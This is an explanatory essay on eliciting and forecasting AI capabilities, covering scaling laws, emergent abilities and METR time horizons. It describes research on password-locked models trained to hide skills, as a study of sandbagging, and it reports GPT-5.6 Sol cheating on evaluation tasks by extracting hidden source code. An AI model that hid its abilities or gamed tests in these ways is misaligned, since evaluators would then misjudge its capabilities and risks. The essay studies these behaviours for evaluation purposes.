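Nobody knew in advance what Astra ought to score, so the testers couldn't be sure when they had reached its limit. To find out how often elicitation misses a skill, researchers need a model whose skills they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password, and compared the result with what the model could do when given the password.

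For coding, for example, they took a model with 7 billion parameters and trained it to give the poor answers that a model with 1 billion would give. They did the same for mathematics, multiple-choice exams and critiques of faulty code. An ordinary user would have mistaken the locked model for a weak one.

On tasks that require a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good worked solution was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice exams took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries so little information. A model locked on several kinds of problem often recovered on all of them after training on one, even when each had its own password. But examples from a subject that had never been locked helped very little.

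The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used solutions from a weaker model, many of them wrong, the locked model did better than the weaker model but often stayed well below its own hidden level, and more examples didn't close the gap. Its code critiques stayed below the hidden level even with good examples, probably because the locked model could not imitate their style well. When the examples came from the same source as the hidden skill, the gap almost disappeared.

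Testers who have no good examples but can recognise a right answer can use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens the successful ones. This recovered most of the hidden skill in code and critiques, provided the locked model's initial visible answers were not too bad. In mathematics, the locked model was imitating a 1-billion-parameter model that almost never found a correct solution, so there were too few successes to strengthen. A model locked into producing random tokens, like the imaginary program UNIFORM, produced no successes to strengthen.

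These failures matter most for claims about very strong systems. If a model can do something that no human expert can demonstrate, testers can train it only on examples that are worse than what it could produce. They may still be able to check its answers, but checking helps only if the model sometimes produces a good answer.

Real hidden skills may be harder to recover. A password is a simple switch, and the researchers trained the skill into the model shortly before hiding it, so it may have remained easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this worry on very small models that were locked throughout training instead of afterwards. Those models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, which was still not many. The researchers also didn't try to make the locks resist clever prompting, so their models can't be used to test whether prompting reliably finds hidden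 skills.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) compared three ways of recovering a hidden ability: prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which directly alters the model's internal activity while it runs. The study tested them on ordinary password-locked models and on a tougher kind made with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts the protected task without the password. On multiple-choice questions, good prompts recovered the ability from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the tougher kind. Someone who used only prompts on that task would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't write the code.

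Together, the two studies suggest that if a model still fails after testers have fine-tuned it on good demonstrations, this is fairly strong evidence that it lacks the skill, at least for the ways of hiding a skill that anyone has tried. Failure is much weaker evidence if testers have only prompted the model.

### Converting better use into training computation

Elicitation can make a large difference, but it is hard to compare a technique that adds 10 points on a mathematics test with one that adds 25 on a test of web research. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the model's training computation to get the same improvement. Let P(C) be the score of a model trained with computation C and used in the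 ordinary way. If a technique raises that score to P*, its compute-equivalent gain is the number g for which P(gC) = P*.

A 2021 experiment illustrates the calculation. OpenAI researchers gave primary-school maths word problems to models of the GPT-3 family. They had a model write 100 solutions to each problem and trained a second model, called a verifier, to choose the most promising. With the verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters did slightly better than a model with 175 billion that gave one answer. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text. If both models were trained on about the same amount of text, the larger one took 175/6, or about 29, times as much computation to train. On these problems, the verifier therefore improved performance about as much as a 29-fold increase in training computation.

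The gain cost more money, because the model had to generate 100 answers instead of one. It also applies only to that test and those models, which are now several generations old. The same verifier would produce a much smaller gain on a task where the 100 answers almost never included a correct one. If no amount of extra training would have produced the improvement, as when a tool lets a model look up today's news, g has no finite value.

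In 2023, Davidson and colleagues surveyed published results on techniques of this sort. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. These gains can't simply be added to the abilities of a 2026 model, because developers have since built many of the techniques into their models. For example, step-by-step reasoning began as a way to prompt models such as GPT-3, and OpenAI later trained its model o1 to do it unprompted. Telling a newer model to reason step by step will therefore probably improve its performance much less.

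### What published studies leave out

To judge whether a reported failure is still relevant, a reader needs to know which model the researchers tested and how they used it. Many papers don't report this. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched for academic papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. They found 18,574 and could obtain the full text of 4,766.

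Only 18.4 per cent of the full papers stated when the researchers ran the tests. The date matters because a company may change the model behind a product's name. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2 per cent reported whether it was on, and only 2.2 per cent of abstracts did. Yet an estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts, after correction, drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general instead of the model tested.

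Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models were behind the best available at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, which is about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later and larger Claude Opus 4.5. But most of the test dates were estimates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median model was still behind, but by only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may exaggerate the lag, or researchers who report their methods carefully may also choose newer models, and the audit doesn't provide a way to tell which explanation is right.

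Small handicaps can add up. In one illustration, nine aspects of a test, such as the prompt, the tools and the reasoning mode, each let a model show 95 per cent of what it could otherwise do. If their effects are independent, the test captures 0.95^9, or 63 per cent, of the model's ability. At 90 per cent each, it captures 39 per cent. The source acknowledges that the effects are not independent in practice, since a good harness can make up for a poor prompt.

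None of this proves that any of the papers' conclusions are false. A new model with tools will still fail some tasks that an old model failed without them. But a claim such as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" puts an upper bound on what a whole class of systems can do, and a study of one cheap model with its reasoning mode switched off can't support it. Finding out how many of the failures persist would require rerunning the studies, which Gringras and Salahshoor did not do.

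### Lower bounds and safety margins

A developer that tests its own model has better access than an academic researcher and can remove the training that makes the model refuse. Its result is still a lower bound, because it tests for a few weeks with the methods it knows, while customers may use the model for years and will find other methods. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 30.16 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The model was tested only at high reasoning effort because the testing window was short. TNW reports that Nvidia later built a harness in which the same model cleared every level.

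A published score can also be too high. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, quoted by TNW, use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. If results vary by chance, the best of many runs will overstate what the model reliably does. This can't explain much of Astra's 99.9 per cent, since the worst of its six runs in the same harness scored 96.7 per cent. Still, a score is a trustworthy lower bound on a model's ability only if the tester also reports the runs that went badly.

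Underestimating a model is more dangerous than overestimating it when the question is whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Anyone who downloads a model's parameters can fine-tune it and strip out its safety training. Before OpenAI released the parameters of gpt-oss to the public in 2025, its researchers therefore fine-tuned the model themselves, and tried to make it as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that these versions still did worse than o3, a model that OpenAI already offered through its own service and had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas.

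This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released, because the people trying to bring out its abilities were experts with plenty of computing power. It gives a reasonable estimate of what a skilled group could have achieved with the methods of 2025. It doesn't show the most that people could achieve with later training methods or better tools, and they could still use those on copies they have already downloaded, which OpenAI can't recall. The comparison with o3 also depends on whether OpenAI found the limits of o3.

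Companies' safety frameworks, which set out the tests a model must pass before release, allow for this gap in different ways. One way is to test under conditions as favourable as a determined attacker could arrange. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for evaluations with the best available harness, the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It also calls for fine-tuning if the company plans to release the parameters. Anthropic's October 2024 policy added an informal forecast by staff of whether further training or better elicitation would change the result before the next round of tests.

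Another way is to set a warning level below the level of real concern. The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in 2023 and since rewritten, set it a factor of six below, measured in effective training computation, which also counts improvements in training methods. The policy required tests after every fourfold increase in this measure. If a model was just below the warning level at one test, its effective computation could increase fourfold before the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the level of real concern.

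A factor of 1.5 is much smaller than the fivefold and twentyfold gains that Davidson and colleagues found for single techniques in the same year. To deal with those, a separate rule in the policy required repeating the tests every three months in case fine-tuning or tools had improved. That can work while a company runs the model on its own computers, since it can add safeguards or withdraw access if a new technique turns out to be dangerous. If people can download the model, the margin set at release has to cover every later improvement, and nobody yet has a good way to work out how large that margin should be.

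## Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

A larger model can't be tested before it is built, so a forecast of what it will do has to rely on smaller models. OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind for GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. It also predicted GPT-4's results on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth as much.

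### A curve through small training runs

Researchers calculate a language model's loss by taking minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and averaging this over a large body of text. A model that always gave the correct next token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

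As developers use more computation, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. A formula for such a curve is called a scaling law, and OpenAI used this one:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss and C is the amount of training computation. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computation a developer used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant a is how far the loss is above c when C equals one unit. The exponent b is negative and determines how quickly the loss approaches c.

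In an invented example, a developer trains three small models with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of computation, and their losses are 4, 3 and 2.5. The only curve of this form through all three points has c = 2, a = 2 and b of about −0.15. The part of the loss above 2 is 2 for the first model, 1 for the second and 0.5 for the third, so it halves with each hundredfold increase in computation. For a model trained with 100 million units, 10,000 times as much as the largest of the three, it should halve twice more, to 0.125, so the forecast loss is 2.125.

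Small errors in the smaller models' losses become larger errors in the forecast. If the third model's loss had been 2.55 instead of 2.5, perhaps because its developer chose a slightly poor setting, the forecast would have been about 2.26. An error of 0.05 in one small run becomes an error of 0.13 in the forecast. Developers usually fit the curve to more runs than they need, which averages out some of these errors.

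OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, because the report doesn't disclose GPT-4's size, training data or training computation.

### From loss to working programs

It is hard to tell from a model's loss whether it can write software, so OpenAI made a second forecast, for HumanEval, a test in which the model writes short Python functions. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that work. OpenAI found that minus the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a set of problems, was roughly αC^(−k), where α and k are positive constants. As the computation C grows, this average shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100 per cent.

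The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so every small model must solve every problem at least once in many attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

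The forecast succeeded, but it covered only problems that much smaller models could already solve occasionally, predicting how often a larger model would solve them. It left out problems that the small models never solved, which is where an entirely new ability would show up.

Forecasters outside the company had less information. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions* describes an attempt to estimate GPT-4's loss and then convert it into a score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The forecast was 79.4 per cent, compared with a previous record of 75.2. GPT-4 scored 86.4. The forecaster correctly predicted a new record, but expected only about three-eighths of the actual improvement.

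### Why a task score is harder to predict

The loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, and it falls whenever the model gives the right token a little more probability. A score on a multiple-choice test is based on fewer answers, and most of these small changes don't affect it. The score also depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10 per cent and the most tempting wrong answer 5 per cent, while a larger model gives them 20 and 30 per cent. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer, but it picks the wrong one.

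In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) calculated the correlation between training computation and model score for each question in twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using five families of models. On a set of school science questions, about 90 per cent of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the right answer. That share fell to about 40 per cent when the score also took account of the listed wrong answers. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. To predict an exam result, a forecaster therefore also has to predict how much probability a model that doesn't exist yet will give each wrong answer.

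### Emergent abilities and the choice of measure

Some abilities seem to appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and collects dozens of examples. In one, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems over several tenfold increases in training computation, until the score rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Extending the earlier flat trend would have led to the wrong prediction that larger models would also score close to zero.

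Something similar happened with a test called Word in Context. The largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing, and GPT-3's developers suggested that its design or training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, trained with about five times as much computation as the largest Chinchilla, later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed. The earlier results were therefore a poor guide to what models of this type could do.

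*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If a task requires ten correct tokens in a row, and the model has probability p of getting each one right, independently of the others, then its chance of completing the task is p^10.

| Accuracy on each token | Chance of ten correct in a row |
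|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.1% |
| 0.9 | about 35% |
| 0.99 | about 90% |

A researcher who gives credit only for complete answers will see scores near zero at first and then a steep rise, even if p improves gradually. A small test can also make a model look completely unable to do a task that it occasionally gets right. A model that succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time has about a nine in ten chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

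Schaeffer and colleagues checked this by asking models of the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they kept the strict measure but used many more questions, even the small models did better than chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two measures. One required an exact match, and the other counted only whether the model preferred the correct option. Using similarly strict measures, they also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any.

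They admitted that a model's errors on successive tokens aren't independent, and did not claim that models never gain abilities suddenly. Their explanation is convincing for the arithmetic cases because it correctly predicted the results of changing the measure and using a larger test.

The choice of measure can determine whether larger models seem better or worse. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that when language models forecast uncertain quantities, the more capable models score better than the less capable ones under one standard scoring rule and worse under another, on the same outputs.

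### Jumps that remain

The reply is less helpful to someone who needs a forecast. A program with one wrong token may not run, so its user cares about the strict measure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes this objection, and adds that researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved while the scores stayed close to chance, but they could not tell from this when the scores would rise. In the ten-token example, a forecaster can convert the smooth measure into the strict one by calculating p^10, but for most real tasks nobody knows the formula.

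Some jumps in performance also remain under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured performance on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese, by the probability the model gave to the correct answer and by the squared error of its probabilities. Both measures are continuous, but performance still began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain level.

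Chance also plays a part. Developers start training from random parameter values, so two models of identical design can turn out differently. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained to add fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that in small models from the Pythia family, the same ability appeared at different points in training depending on the random start, and in some of the smallest models it never appeared. Larger models acquired abilities earlier on average. If researchers train only one model of each size, as they usually must when the models are expensive, they may mistake a lucky run for a threshold in model size.

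*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. Some jumps may also be predictable from changes inside the model. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings and tracked when each formed a component that attends to the previous token. Models that formed it earlier also learned earlier to continue repeated patterns, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The component typically appeared about 15 per cent of the training run before the ability did. But in an artificial language where the component was useful for something else, it gave a false alarm in all ten models that Howe had prevented from gaining the ability. A more specific combination of signs gave no false alarms. The method works only if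 researchers already know which component an ability depends on, which they don't for most abilities of large models.

### When larger models did worse

Everything so far assumes that larger models do at least as well as smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The contest received 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes. In one winning task, the model has to write a sentence that begins like a famous quotation but ends differently, and larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. In another, called Hindsight Neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. The examples in the prompt are all good bets that won or bad bets that lost. In the final question, the outcome doesn't match the odds, and larger models were more often misled by the examples.

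The measurement reply doesn't explain these results, because the winning entries measured performance by loss. A forecaster who extended the curves would have predicted even worse performance from the next generation of models.

For most of the tasks, that prediction soon failed. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, whose largest version was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Performance still fell with size on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and improved throughout on one. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 also reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite reversal on a task where the model must ignore instructions hidden in a piece of text. Performance first improved with size and then declined.

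Wei and colleagues suggested that each task contains an easier, distracting one, such as completing the quotation. On their account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distracting one and so score worse, and the largest can ignore it and do what the prompt asks. This explanation fits the pattern, but they didn't test it, and the largest PaLM model often did no better than the smallest. Adding one worked example to the prompt stopped or reversed the decline on all four tasks where scores were still falling as models grew.

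Newer models still have this problem to some degree. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models from several recent open families do worse than smaller ones. These problems make up 4 to 11 per cent of each benchmark. Some of the reversals may be flukes, since searching a large set of problems will turn up a few by chance.

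### Later forecasting methods

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models as OpenAI did. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed a cheaper approach called observational scaling laws. They took benchmark scores from about 100 existing models and found that a few underlying dimensions of ability accounted for most of the differences in scores. They then related these dimensions to training computation within each family of models, and to performance on harder tasks. They could then use GPT-4's scores on simpler tests to predict how well it would work as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks.

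The approach needs no new training, but public models differ in much more than size. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that training on the tested tasks can make performance look more predictable than it is, and that these effects change over time. If newer models have been trained on those tasks, a forecaster may wrongly attribute the resulting gains to size.

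In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues tried to predict jumps directly. They fine-tuned small models on a task and found that these models began to beat chance at a smaller size than models that were only prompted. By varying the number of fine-tuning examples, they estimated where the jump would occur without any. In some cases this correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would make the jump. This is a clever way to get information from models that otherwise fail, but a factor of four is much smaller than the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's coding forecast.

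Task scores also do not always follow a smooth trend. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task scores to loss. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores declined, changed direction, jumped, varied too much to show a pattern or showed no trend. Small changes in the set-up also affected the trend. Scores on one test of common sense formed an irregular curve in one study and a smooth one in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices. The evidence comes from only two research projects, and Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable.

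The gap in computation between the smaller models and the target also limits these forecasts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested forecasts of pass rates by hiding the largest model's results and predicting them from smaller models. The forecasts were useful when the largest of the smaller models had used at least about a hundredth of the target's computation, and unreliable when it had used less. OpenAI reported success with about a thousandth, but on selected problems and with models it had trained specifically for the comparison.

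Instead of using a fixed formula, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99 per cent, compared with 3.56 per cent for a standard S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data. Because it relies on a model's past accuracy, it is better suited to predicting how a known ability will develop than to predicting a new one.

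The most encouraging result of 2026 is that well-tuned small models can accurately predict the loss of somewhat larger ones. Earlier researchers had often found scaling laws unreliable in small models, and two influential studies had disagreed about whether developers should use extra computation mainly for more parameters or equally for parameters and text. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trace much of the unreliability to poor tuning. Developers choose many settings before training, such as how much each step may change the parameters, and small models are very sensitive to them. When the researchers tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 a rough one appeared, and with 256 it was accurate, even for models with only 4 million parameters. But the largest model they used to test the law was only about eight times the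 size of the largest they had fitted it to, and they warn that small errors compound when the law is used to predict much larger models.

### What has to stay the same

OpenAI fitted its curve to models trained by the same method as GPT-4. This condition is easy to miss because the formula's only input is C. The formula works when the other factors that affect the result stay fixed or change regularly with size.

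Forecasting a large model's abilities from smaller ones requires that they all learn from the same data. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and design. If the data changes, the loss can fall without improving the ability in question. For example, a new set of textbooks might improve a model's chemistry but not its translation. Forecasting a score also requires using the same test, prompt and marking scheme for every model, and the developers must have tuned the small models as carefully as the large one.

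Reasoning training broke the link between computation and ability in a more fundamental way. Until about 2024, developers used nearly all of a language model's training computation to teach it to predict text, so C was a fair measure of how much the model had learned. They then began to use large amounts for reinforcement learning, in which models practise on problems with checkable answers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less training computation than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 still did better on most tests of reasoning and coding. A forecaster who applied the old curve to both totals would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

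This is consistent with the scaling law for loss, which covers only training on text prediction. But ability now depends on at least three quantities: the computation used for predicting text, for practising problems and for producing each answer. Forecasters need to state how all three will grow, and they can't use an old curve fitted to the first to predict the effects of the others.

A company can often meet these conditions for a model it has already designed by training smaller versions with the same data and methods. The claim is then about a specific machine, like the careful engineer's claim about the sixteen-bit adder. People outside the company more often want to know what its next model will do, whatever the company decides to change. To predict that, some researchers plot performance, such as the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, against release date instead of computation.

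## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI agents complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known chart of AI performance against release date. The chart shows the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure and found that the length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper predicted that, if the trend continued and also held for real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month.

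### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used from January 2026 until an update in November had 228 tasks, which took people from about a second to at most 30 hours. A program could mark each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, then averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no usable times, it relies on an estimate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the professionals know about as much of the background as a new employee would, so someone familiar with the project would probably be faster.

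METR then runs an AI agent on every task several times and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the formula for the agent's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number h is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The number β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of t, p follows an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent should succeed on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

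Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works alone for two hours. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always passed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

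This is black-box evidence, because METR needs to know only whether each attempt passed, not the model's size, training or internal workings. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that even the release date plays no part until METR draws the chart. The chart therefore doesn't rank GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 just because GPT-5 used less training computation. But dates don't cause progress, so anyone who extends the line is assuming that companies will keep finding improvements at the same pace, whether from larger models, more practice on problems or better harnesses.

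### Rival doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) published revised horizons for 14 models, including these:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 |
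| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 |

METR calculated that the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Dror Poleg, who maintains a chart based on METR's data, gives later fits of about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The choice of starting date greatly affects a forecast. Over one year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6, one of 131 days by about 7, and one of 89 days by about 17.

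The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's January revision enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. The models had not changed, but GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

The pace could slow down or speed up. It could slow because part of the recent speed may come from a one-time move to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which METR's tasks resemble. It could speed up because AI may be accelerating its own development. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) describes a METR report which found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast on certain tasks in 2026 as in earlier years. The researchers estimated that the use of AI in research and development could explain about 80 per cent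 of the acceleration. A trend line fitted to past releases can't show which effect will be larger.

### Forecasting Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 73 days after Opus 4.5. Someone with METR's January table could have forecast its horizon by starting from 320 minutes and applying a doubling time:

320 × 2^(73/89) ≈ 565 minutes, or 9.4 hours

320 × 2^(73/196) ≈ 414 minutes, or 6.9 hours

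METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, above both forecasts and closer to the faster one. The figures are not strictly comparable, because only the estimate for Opus 4.6, not the 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, includes a correction that METR made in March. The correction fixed an error that had made METR's fitted curves too shallow, and it lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. If it took the full 20 per cent off Opus 4.5, the forecasts would fall to 7.5 and 5.5 hours, even further below the result.

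A more serious difficulty is that METR can't measure Opus 4.6's time horizon precisely enough to choose between the forecasts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which includes both forecasts. In its March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) also recalculated the horizon without the 34 tasks it had made public, and got 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference came from a group of five tasks on which Opus 4.6 did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

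Over a longer period the forecasts diverge enough to compare. By the time OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, 283 days after Opus 4.5, the 196-day rate predicted a horizon of about 14.5 hours and the 89-day rate about 48. METR published new measurements in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra and other recent models have a horizon of about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the faster forecast was much closer. The comparison is rough because METR had added much longer tasks by then, but the slower forecast would be right only if the change of tasks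 accounted for nearly a threefold difference.

Kwa and colleagues' original prediction now looks cautious. Two more doublings would increase the task length from a working week to a month. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would happen by about April 2027, almost three years before the original five years are up. This would apply only to tasks like METR's, at a 50 per cent success rate.

### Where the measurements run out

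METR needs tasks that an agent usually fails, as well as tasks it usually passes, to estimate the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. By 2026 it was running out of tasks that the best models failed. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version of its task set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. In May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's analysis suggests that four out of five of its estimates of task length are within a factor of four of the true length, which for an eight-hour task is a range of two to 32 hours.

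When the long tasks provide so little information, results on short ones can distort the estimate. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so a few actual failures make the whole curve shallower, and it then reaches 50 per cent success at a longer task length. The shallower curve also lowers the estimated horizon at higher success rates. Opus 4.6's horizon at an 80 per cent success rate was only a little over an hour.

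GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, caused a different problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
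|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model that steals the answer isn't working at the task, so the attempt is no evidence of ability and can't be counted as a success. But counting it as a failure treats the model as unable to do something it may not have tried to do honestly. Leaving these attempts out is the most principled choice, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

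METR considered none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other test scores and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far ahead of existing models. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but because it relies on the trend, Sol's result can't also serve as an independent test of the trend.

### Tasks without an automatic mark

In a January note published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors argued that many people overstated the precision of the horizons and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success, but most jobs don't. The original study found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later work found a large drop in performance when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

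OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46 per cent of the company's real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. A 50 per cent horizon of about three hours is less than a tenth of a working week. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart, and forecasts such as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He adds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied.

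Naam is right about the level, but the evidence on the rate of growth is less clear. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the length of task they could complete at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. This is at least as fast as METR's original trend. A doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced almost a fourfold increase, and OpenAI's figures don't show whether growth was that fast.

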